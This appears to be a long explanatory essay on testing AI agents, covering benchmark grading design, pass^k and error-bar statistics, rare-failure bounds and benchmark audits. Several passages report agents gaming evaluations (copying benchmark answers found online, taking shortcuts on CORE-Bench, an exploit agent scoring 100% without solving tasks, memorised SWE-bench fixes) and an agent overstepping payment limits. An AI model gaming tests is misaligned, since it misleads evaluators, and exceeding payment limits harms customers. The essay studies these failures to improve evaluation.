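Tests that fail in step 2 and pass in step 3 are called *fail-to-pass* tests, and show whether the problem is fixed. Tests that pass both times are called *pass-to-pass* tests, and show whether the rest of the software still works. The researchers discarded candidates with no fail-to-pass test, which left 2,294 tasks. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so most of the tests check whether the change broke something else.

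The agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, but not the tests used to grade it. The grader applies the agent's changes and runs both groups of tests. The agent passes only if every test passes, regardless of how it wrote the fix. The programmer's original fix is the reference solution.

A weakness of this design is that programmers usually write tests to confirm their own fix, not to accept every fix that would work. Jimenez and colleagues used test logs to find and remove tasks that seemed to require an agent to guess an arbitrary name, but subtler cases remain. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a problem report about Django, a toolkit for building websites, in which a date-entry field crashed when somebody submitted an enormous year. The only request in the report is that the crash stop, but the test passes only if the code returns exactly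 "0-0-0". A programmer who made the field return the submitted values, as it already does for other invalid dates, would have fixed the crash but failed the test.

Aggarwal and Hu used two LLM judges to look for such tests. The judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that human reviewers had already screened. The judges had to answer a question that is useful to anyone who writes test cases: if several competent people read the instructions but saw neither the tests nor the original solution, would every correct solution they might reasonably write pass?

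### Tau-bench: a simulated customer and an expected database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has become the usual test for customer-service agents. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing a database. A simulated customer follows instructions that the agent never sees. When the customer ends the conversation, code grades the result.

In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. Under her instructions, she prefers whichever saves her more money and wants to know both amounts. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle, with the refund going to the right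 credit card, and if "54.04" and "41.64" both appear in its messages. It can look up any information in any order.

Yao and colleagues write the score as

r = r<sub>action</sub> × r<sub>output</sub>

The score is the product of two factors, each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the messages contain the required text. A correct database therefore can't make up for a missing answer, or the reverse.

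This comparison works only if each task has a single correct end state. If Mei's instructions didn't say which option she preferred, a good agent could leave the database in either of two states, and one of them would fail. Yao and colleagues therefore repeatedly ran each task, read what happened and tightened the customer's instructions until they could find no ambiguity. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined every task with a low success rate. Even so, *J-tau* (2026), which presents a similar Japanese benchmark, reports that the revised tau-bench still contains some unsolvable tasks and some without a fixed right answer. The alternative, which Zhu and colleagues recommend, is to list every acceptable end state. That keeps the customer more natural but is laborious when there are many end states.

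Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the score misses some policy violations. An agent that returns the bottle without first asking Mei to confirm has broken the policy, but the run passes because the database is the same.

Some problems require the customer to act, such as when a phone has no signal because it is in airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to tau-bench, added a telecoms company whose simulated customers have their own tools, including one that switches airplane mode on and off. The researchers built these tasks from small faults. Each fault has functions that create it, functions that fix it, and functions that check the final state, for instance that the phone has service. The researchers generated 2,285 tasks by combining faults, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

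They also tested every task's final check, which has to pass after a script applies the whole solution and fail if any step is missing. The second requirement is easy to forget, but it catches tasks that an agent could pass with part of the work undone.

Simulated customers make mistakes too. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. In 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecoms ones, the customer made an error that prevented the agent from completing the task. The researchers attribute the lower telecoms figure to the customer's tools, which restrict what it can do and show it the true state of the phone. Newer models may play customers better, but a shop should read some of its own simulated conversations before blaming the agent for failures.

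### Stating what must not have changed

An agent can make the change the customer wanted and also do harm. Banerjee and colleagues describe an agent that processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply was fine, and it had called the required tools in the required order. The problem was visible only in the database, where the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

Comparing the whole final database with the expected one, as tau-bench does, catches this automatically. In a realistic system, though, fields such as "last updated" differ on every run, so an exact comparison would fail everybody. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, solve this by comparing the database before and after the run. Their grader lists every row that the agent added, deleted or altered. Each change must either match one that the task's author asked for or affect only fields that the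 author chose to ignore. Any other change fails the run. (Pysklo and colleagues write that tau-bench doesn't check for unwanted changes elsewhere, but the original paper requires the entire database to match.)

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a similar comparison for 507 business tasks. In a retail return, for example, the grader fails an agent that opens a duplicate support ticket, even if the refund is correct. Banerjee and colleagues instead name records that the agent must leave alone. This takes less work but protects only the records the test writer thought of. Forbidding every unlisted change is safer, but it wrongly fails some agents, such as one that adds a harmless note to the order when the test writer hasn't allowed for notes.

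Even a complete before-and-after comparison misses some errors. If an agent cancels the wrong order and then restores it exactly, the comparison shows no difference. An agent could also open a stranger's order and look at the address without changing any data. An email to the wrong person may not appear in the database either, though a tester can fix that by having the test environment store outgoing emails in a table and including the table in the comparison. Banerjee and colleagues cover some of the remaining gaps by using the trajectory to check tool calls, and they fail a run for attempting a forbidden action even if the tool refused it.

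### The kettle test in full

Written out completely, the kettle task looks like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input: opening message | "The kettle from order 4417 leaks. I'd like my $60 back." |
| Input: details the customer gives if asked | Her email address and postcode. She doesn't want a replacement or store credit. |
| Starting data: date | 14 March |
| Starting data: orders | Order 4417: one kettle, $60, delivered 5 March, paid with the card ending 8210, no refund yet. Order 4471, same customer: another $60 kettle, delivered 20 January. |
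| Starting data: policy | Refunds within 30 days of delivery, to the original card only. The money arrives within five days. |
| Required change | Exactly one new row in the refunds table: order 4417, $60, card ending 8210, status "issued" |
| Ignored changes | The status and "last updated" fields of order 4417 |
| Forbidden changes | Every other new, deleted or altered row in any table, including a second refund, a refund for order 4471 or a store credit |
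| Required in the reply | The shop has issued a refund of $60 to the original card, and it should arrive within five days |
| Forbidden in the reply | Any promise that the policy doesn't support, such as a free replacement |

The second order is included to catch an agent that confuses 4417 with 4471. Because the customer refuses a replacement or credit, only one end state is acceptable. Code can compare the tables, and an LLM judge can check the reply. A colleague who has never discussed the task with its author should be able to grade a run from this table alone, but couldn't tell whether the agent had checked the customer's identity, because none of the criteria depends on it.

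The result of each check is worth storing along with the overall verdict. A run that issued the right refund but didn't mention the five days is much closer to acceptable than one that refunded the wrong order, which is why Anthropic recommends giving partial credit. The shop's 184 passes, though, include only runs that met every criterion.

### The score of an agent that does nothing

Before trusting a set of tasks, the tester should run an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues tried this on tau-bench, and the agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passed, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end unchanged, and the grader required no particular text in the reply. On the airline tasks, the do-nothing agent beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which had scored about 35%.

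The researchers also tried an agent that replied with all the data in the database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, slightly more than the other agent, because a few additional tasks only required text that was bound to appear in the reply. Repeating the trials wouldn't expose either agent, since each behaves identically every time. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the score of a trivial agent next to the real results.

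If the shop's grader checked only the database, an agent that does nothing would pass the 10 refusal tasks and score 25%. The pass criteria for those tasks should therefore also cover the reply. For the kettle that arrived 41 days ago, the agent must tell the customer that the 30-day limit has passed. An agent that does nothing then fails every task.

A second, equally informative baseline for this shop is a simple script that refunds whatever order the customer names. It could pass up to 30 tasks, or 75%, without reading the policy. Compared with that, 92% is less impressive, so the shop should report results for the refund tasks and the refusal tasks separately.

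Results from CRM-Agent-Bench support reporting separate figures for obeying prohibitions and completing tasks. Across 16 systems, 91.2% of runs on tasks with explicit prohibitions broke none of them, but only 66.8% also did everything the task required. A test that checked only for forbidden changes would have made these agents seem much more capable than they were.

### New abilities and old ones

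A good pass rate for a set of tasks depends on their purpose. *Capability tests* measure whether an agent can do something new. They should start with a low pass rate, so that the team has something to improve. *Regression tests* measure whether the agent can still do what it did before, so their pass rate should be close to 100%. A drop probably means that a recent change broke something.

The kettle case belongs among the regression tests once the agent handles it reliably. A capability test might involve an order that the customer paid for partly with a gift card and received in two parcels. Anthropic suggests moving such a task to the regression set once the agent passes it consistently, to detect whether the agent later loses the ability.

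A single pass rate for both sets can hide a serious problem. Suppose a new version of the refund agent passes ten more tests on difficult gift-card orders and ten fewer on ordinary kettle orders. The total is still 184 out of 200, but the agent is now worse at the requests the shop receives most often.

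## Running the tests and reading the pass rate

Running each of the shop's 40 tasks once would cost a fifth as much as running it five times, and many published results rest on a single run per task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much chance affects such results. They tested three models in two harnesses at two randomness settings, and ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Each combination's best score was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above its worst, even though nothing changed between the ten runs. One agent averaged 23.9%, with scores from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who tested that agent once before a change and once after could easily see a three-point improvement that was due only to chance.

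Setting the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero doesn't solve this. The agents varied at least as much at zero as at higher temperatures. At zero the model should always pick the most likely next word, but the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently depending on what else it is processing. In one case, two runs of the same agent began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words) before their wording diverged slightly. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, reports that 113 of 980 tasks passed in one of two runs at temperature zero and failed in the other.

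*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce noise, because this also changes the behaviour being measured. The shop should test at the temperature it will use with customers.

### pass@k and pass^k

Several trials per task show how consistently an agent passes as well as how often. Testers use these measures:

- *pass@1* is the probability that a single run passes. The ordinary pass rate estimates it.
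- *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs passes.
- *pass^k* is the probability that all k runs pass. The tau-bench paper introduced it.

An agent that passes a task 75% of the time has a 98% chance of passing at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and a 42% chance of passing all three (pass^3). The gap between the two measures widens as the number of attempts grows.

pass@k is useful when something can pick out the good attempt. A programmer can ask for five versions of a fix and keep whichever passes the project's tests. It is useless for refunds, because a customer gets only one run, and five attempts at the same refund might pay her five times. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that customers rely on to work every time.

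To estimate either measure for a task, the tester runs it n times and counts the passes, c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The tester then averages over all tasks. Suppose the kettle task passes in 4 of 5 runs. Those five runs form ten pairs, and both runs passed in six of them, so the task's pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% pass rate would give 64%, which is too high on average because squaring in effect pairs some runs with themselves. The formulas are *unbiased*, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many repetitions of the whole test. They work only when k is no larger than n, so the shop can't estimate pass^10 from its five trials. When k equals n, pass^k is the share of tasks that passed every time.

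The shop's 92% pass rate is consistent with very different values of pass^5. If every task passes with probability 0.92, pass^5 is 0.92<sup>5</sup>, or 66%. But 36 tasks that always pass and 4 that pass once in five also give 184 passes, and then pass^5 is 90%. The developers would then have four tasks to investigate, which may all involve something specific, such as gift cards. If the failures are spread evenly, any customer's request might fail, and no particular kind of request needs fixing.

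### How consistent agents are

Real agents tend to fall between these extremes, and a steady average can hide results that change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five repeats of a coding test with 32 scenarios. The overall score barely moved, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100, yet only 15 scenarios passed every time. One always failed and 16 varied. Those 16 were half of the total, although the paper calls them a small set.

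*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer, and *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research problems such as planning and scheduling. Like Bjarnason and colleagues, both found large gaps between what an agent can do and what it does every time.

| Agent and kind of task | k | At least one of k runs passes | All k runs pass |
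|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, fixing bugs (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, fixing bugs (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5, desktop tasks (Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues) | 10 | about 78% | about 36% |
| Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 32 operations research tasks (*ORAgentBench*) | 3 | 56.3% | 21.9% |

Stronger models than these exist in late 2026, so it matters whether consistency improves as models do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on tau-bench and on GAIA, a test of general assistants. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where p is the probability that the agent passes. The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half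 the time. The refund agent would average 0.71 if its failures were spread evenly and 0.94 if they all came from four weak tasks. Consistency stayed low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A broader reliability score, which also covered rephrased instructions, faulty tools and the agents' confidence in their own work, rose moderately on tau-bench over those two years and hardly at all on GAIA. These results are only suggestive, because they come from two benchmarks with one harness each.

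Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested newer models in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). They wrote 136 easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and three variants of each with different names, order or layout, then asked all 544 questions six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, the probability of getting all 16 answers right when each version of a question is asked four times.

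That figure is below 97% but well above the roughly 60% we would expect if errors were random and the models had to answer correctly all 16 times. Many errors therefore recur on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.5% correctly on all four of four tries, so its remaining errors are mostly on the same questions each time. Across all 18 models tested, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

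Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed and gave the models no tools, so these percentages don't apply to a refund agent. The variants are still worth copying, so the shop could phrase the kettle complaint in four ways and check that the agent handles all of them.

### The margin of error

A pass rate from 200 runs is an estimate. If the runs were independent, the usual way to express the uncertainty would be a Wilson interval, which behaves well for percentages near 0 or 100. With pass rate p, n runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

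[p + z<sup>2</sup>/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z<sup>2</sup>/4n<sup>2</sup>)] / (1 + z<sup>2</sup>/n)

For 184 passes in 200 runs, this gives about 87% to 95%.

Five runs of one task are not independent evidence, because they share the same customer, database and any flaw in the grader. If one run fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Runs of different tasks can also fail together. Anthropic gives the example of trials that all fail because the test machine is short of memory.

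Treating each task as one observation fixes this. The tester computes the share of passes for each task, takes the standard deviation of those 40 shares, and divides it by √40. The result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. With four weak tasks, the standard error is 3.8 points, twice the 1.9 points that 200 independent runs would give. If the agent's true pass rate is 92% on every task, the two calculations match on average.

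The tester can use a *bootstrap* to get an interval. A program draws 40 tasks at random from the original 40, allowing repeats and keeping each task's five runs together, and computes the pass rate. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the pass rates. With four weak tasks, that range is about 84% to 98%.

Mistakes in calculating standard errors are common and can be large. On a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

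The wider interval applies to how the agent would do on other tasks like these, so it includes the luck of which 40 tasks the shop happened to write. If the shop only wants to know what score the same 40 tasks would produce next time, four weak tasks would move that score by no more than about two points either way. Extra trials reduce the luck of individual runs but not the luck of task selection. In an example of Miller's, where task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, going from one run per task to six cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by five ninths. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, and any further reduction requires more tasks.

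No formula for the interval can correct for a badly chosen set of tasks. The shop took its tasks from complaints and manual tests rather than a random sample of requests, so the pass rate on its customers' requests may fall outside the interval.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose the shop rewrites the agent's instructions, and the new version passes 176 of 200 runs, or 88%. Whether the four-point drop is more than chance depends on how the eight lost passes are spread across the tasks. Because both versions attempted the same tasks, the tester can subtract the old pass rate from the new one for each task, then find the average and standard error of the 40 differences. Miller calls this *paired* analysis. It removes the noise from some tasks being harder than others for both versions.

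| How the tester analyses the drop | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|
| As 400 independent runs, ignoring tasks | −9.9 to +1.9 points |
| Paired, if eight tasks fell from 5 passes to 4 | −6.5 to −1.5 points |
| Paired, if two tasks fell from 5 passes to 1 | −9.5 to +1.5 points |

If eight tasks each lost one pass and none gained any, the new version is very probably worse in general. If the two versions were equally good, each changed task would be as likely to improve as to get worse, and the chance of all eight changing in the same direction would be 1 in 128.

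If the pass rate collapsed on two tasks, the interval includes zero, because two tasks out of 40 are weak evidence about requests in general. Those two tasks may still have got worse, so the shop should run them another 20 times on each version and judge them by the new runs alone, since it picked them for their bad results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) has an example of how much one task can matter. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks and by 0.300 on a single task.

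Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare versions with *McNemar's test*, which counts the tasks that became reliable, meaning the agent now passes them every time (b), and the tasks that stopped being reliable (c). The test computes (b − c)<sup>2</sup>/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The eight small slips score 8 and the two collapses score 2. The researchers also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for how many passes each task gained or lost. They used these tests to show that rewriting vague instructions to state the success criteria made agents more reliable. For the agent with GPT-5, the number of reliable tasks rose by 48.

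A tester can calculate in advance how large a drop a test is likely to detect. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, the drop must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, which is roughly 4 to 8 points for the shop. In an example by Miller, detecting a three-point difference took 969 tasks. If only the existing tasks matter, repeating them can be enough. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference on their 500 tasks takes 9 full runs of each version of a typical agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Repeating tasks also makes paired comparisons more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison on a 164-question coding test at about 4 points, and at 1 to 2 points after averaging over repeated answers.

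The shop can also measure the noise in its scores by testing the same version twice. If the score moves by three points between those runs, a three-point change after an update is weak evidence that the update had any effect.

### Tracking results over time

Anthropic recommends running the tests after every change to the agent and every model upgrade. The shop needs to decide beforehand how many failures in the regression set should raise an alarm. If an agent normally fails one run in 100, then 36 regression tasks with five trials each will produce at least one failure in five releases out of six, so an alarm at any failure would be too strict. Six or more failures would occur by chance in only about one release in 100, so six failures in total is a reasonable threshold.

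A limit on total failures can miss a fault that affects only one kind of request, so the shop should also set a limit for each task. In about one release in 28, some task in the set would fail two of its five trials by chance. That is rare enough to justify a closer look but not to block the release automatically.

The shop should rerun its tests on a schedule even if its developers have changed nothing, because model providers sometimes point an existing model name at a new version without notice. When it compares an old model with its replacement, it should run both in the same week if the old one is still available, since the harness, the simulated customer or the environment may have changed since the last test.

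Tests become less informative as an agent improves. A capability test on which an agent scores 100% can't measure further progress. Even before that, progress looks slower as scores approach 100%, because only the hardest tasks remain. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code review company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used single-step coding tasks, while the model had improved on longer ones. Qodo then built new tests that showed the improvement. The shop should add harder tasks before it concludes that a new model is no better.

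### What clean runs can prove about rare failures

Some failures are so costly that a 92% pass rate is beside the point. Suppose none of the 200 runs refunded an order twice. This doesn't prove that the agent never does so. If it does so with probability p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

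(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With 200 clean runs, the agent could still be refunding twice in 1.5% of cases, or 150 times in 10,000 refunds. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the shop needs about 3,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the shop needs about 4,700 runs in total.

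The 1.5% bound is optimistic because the 200 runs cover only 40 tasks. If double refunds depend mostly on the type of request, the shop has closer to 40 independent observations, and the bound is about 7%. The bound also applies only to failures that the grader can detect.

A tester can establish a lower failure rate with the same number of runs by concentrating on the dangerous situation. Suppose 1 caller in 100 is an impostor. If the agent turns away the impostor in all 300 varied test runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1% with impostors and 1 in 10,000 across all callers. A random sample of calls would need 30,000 clean runs to establish the same bound. The calculation holds only if the shop has a reliable estimate of how common impostors are and its simulated impostors are as persuasive as real ones.

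Engineers of safety-critical software found long ago that this arithmetic can require an impractical amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some systems had to have a failure probability below 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could establish reliability at that level. They also rejected two shortcuts. The first was to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, which still requires far too much testing. The second was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and assume that the versions fail independently. If two versions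 each failed once in 10,000 cases, they would then fail together only once in 100 million. But nobody can test that assumption at such low failure rates. The same objection applies to having one AI agent check another, especially if both use the same model.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that society often requires critical software to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. A clean test record is weaker evidence than it feels. If a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after 200 runs without a failure, the tester should put the chance of another 200 at 201/401, or about one half. Someone much more confident than that must be relying on evidence other than the tests.

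The main reply is to accept this and look for the other evidence in the system's design. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can prove properties of critical systems mathematically, but only if they design the systems for it, with few interacting parts. Nobody can do this for a large language model yet, but the shop can do it for the software around the model, as with the identity check. A programmer can read a few lines of code and verify that the payment service rejects any second refund for an order.

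This works only for failures that somebody can state as an exact rule, and "Never mislead a customer about the policy" isn't exact enough. For failures without an exact rule, tests can support only fairly modest claims. Littlewood makes the same point about software in general in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

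### What to publish beside a pass rate

Two reports gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The reports had used different harnesses, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) couldn't tell which score to cite after an afternoon of reading. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, they then checked what twelve well-known papers disclose about the tests, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure, scoring full disclosure as 1 and no disclosure as 0.

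The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 for disclosure, against 0.66 for four papers on older question-and-answer tests. AgentBench scored highest of the eight, at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA each scored 0.20. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact software environment by its *digest*, a code computed from the contents that changes whenever they do. A version label isn't enough because someone can later attach the same label to different contents. This was a pilot in which one person scored each paper once, and the scores don't measure the quality of the experiments.

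Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer a template that software can fill in after each test. It includes a headline score but not the score's margin of error. Miller would report that margin and the number of tasks beside every score. A full entry for the refund agent with four weak tasks might look like this.

| Item | What the shop publishes |
|---|---|
| Pass rate | 184 of 200 runs (92%); 95% interval 84% to 98%, resampled by task |
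| Consistency | 36 of 40 tasks passed all five trials (pass^5 of 90%) |
| Tasks | Version of the set; all 40 tasks used; separate results for the 30 refunds and 10 refusals |
| Graders | Version of the database check; model and instructions of the LLM judge |
| Agent | Exact model, date of the runs, instructions, tools, temperature, reasoning effort and step limit |
| Environment | Digest of the software image; model and instructions of the simulated customer |
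| Attempts | One per trial, with no retries and no picking of the best |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time and dollars per run |
| Failures | The 16 failed runs, by task and type |

Reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, belongs on the list because it can greatly change consistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, raising it from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the 16-answer measure from 63.1% to 80.5%. Retries belong on the list too, because if an agent gets three attempts and only the best one counts, its score is pass@3, even if the table labels it a pass rate.

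The shop should also publish the number of passes for each task, so that anyone who later tests another agent on the same 40 tasks can make a paired comparison. The overall pass rate alone doesn't allow this.

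## When the pass rate misstates what the agent can do

A margin of error allows for chance but not for a grader that gives wrong verdicts, and extra runs only repeat those. Suppose an agent really does the job in a share t of its runs, and the grader fails a share a of the good runs and passes a share b of the bad ones. Then

pass rate = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b

If the grader fails 10% of successful runs (a) and passes 10% of unsuccessful ones (b), an agent that succeeds 20% of the time scores 26%, which overstates its ability, while one that succeeds 95% of the time scores 86%, which understates it. False fails therefore matter more as agents improve, unless better agents also find more shortcuts, which would raise b.

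The two errors can also cancel out. If 6 of the shop's 184 passes and 6 of its 16 failures are false, the 92% pass rate is correct, but the developers will investigate refunds that were fine and miss some that went wrong.

### Passes the agent did not earn

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, October 2025) reports 21,730 runs of agents built on 9 models, across 9 benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000. The researchers searched 2,184 of the transcripts with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to look for behaviour the user describes. They checked samples of its findings by hand on three benchmarks, and 87% to 100% were right.

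The AssistantBench benchmark asks practical questions that require some web browsing. In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answer online, either in a paper or on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. An agent looking for a late-night eatery near a park in Connecticut found its exact question there, with the answer "McDonald's", and noted that the data seemed to be for testing AI systems. It then planned to check the restaurant's opening hours. In two other cases the researchers describe, the agent saw the answer and carried on without using it. A tester therefore needs the transcript to tell whether an agent that found the answer also copied it. Eight cases are very few for a study of this size.

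Shortcuts took other forms on CORE-Bench, where the agent has to rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report the results. One agent couldn't complete its simulations, so it named the scheduling method it thought would typically use the most energy. Another was asked about the label on a chart and read the label in the source code instead of producing the chart. That answer may well be correct, but it is poor evidence that the agent can reproduce research.

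Sometimes an agent is given answers from the test. The official tau-bench software includes an agent whose instructions contain worked examples, and Kapoor and colleagues discovered that some of these came from the test. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard all the results. They found the leak only by analyzing the transcripts, though comparing the file of examples with the file of tasks would have exposed it more cheaply.

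The same agent made costly mistakes in flight-booking tasks. It charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget, paid $200 in compensation where the rules allowed $100, and bought a ticket with the wrong card and couldn't reverse the payment. These runs rightly failed, but they got the same zero as a run in which the agent politely gives up, so two agents with equal scores can differ greatly in how much damage they do. Because this agent had seen some of the test, we can't use its runs to estimate how common such mistakes are.

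An agent can score highly on some benchmarks without any ability to do the tasks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the team built an agent to exploit weaknesses in the benchmarks. It scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, without solving any of the tasks. This does not show that any company obtained its published scores this way.

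### Fixes that pass the tests but not the review

In open-source software, a project's maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change, meaning to add it to the official code. In a METR study by Whitfill, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, four maintainers reviewed 296 fixes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks in three projects. About nine in ten had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had once accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them.

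To allow for this strictness, the researchers divided each agent's merge rate by 68%. The adjusted rates were still 24 points below the benchmark scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed.

Only some of the rejected fixes were false passes, meaning that they didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Maintainers rejected others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions, which the benchmark doesn't test. Code quality matters to a company that has to maintain the code, but leaving it out limits what the score measures rather than making the score wrong. The agents also had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Whitfill and colleagues think that better prompting could resolve many of the problems. The newest model they tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from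 2025.

### A benchmark with errors in both directions

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each candidate task, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in about 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the full set of 500.

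Most of these flaws cause correct solutions to fail. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task's description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for something the description leaves out. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

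Whitfill and colleagues had found far fewer false fails than OpenAI did. They showed maintainers fixes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid fix in only one task. The two results are compatible, since OpenAI chose to audit the tasks that looked worst, and a flawed test doesn't reject every valid fix.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. This can cause false passes, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a broken test that a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, a Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. The model's visible reasoning mentions that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all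 three could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes word for word.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark with longer tasks, but retracted that advice after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which describes the audit, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. By then, the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, exceeding the estimated 70% or so of tasks that are sound.

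Some of the broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check too little. The automated part of the audit put these at 4% of the benchmark, and the human reviewers put them at 9%. Neither share is quite enough to explain the excess, even if a model solved every sound task. So unless the audit was too harsh, the top models also passed some tasks whose tests require something the instructions don't mention. The models may have guessed those requirements or seen the answers.

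Ganhotra (2026) concludes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. This seems a modest requirement, given that companies use the scores to choose products.

### Failures that were not the agent's fault

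Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench and later 95%, with no change to the model. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers had found several faults in the benchmark. The grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made the published result impossible to reproduce exactly.

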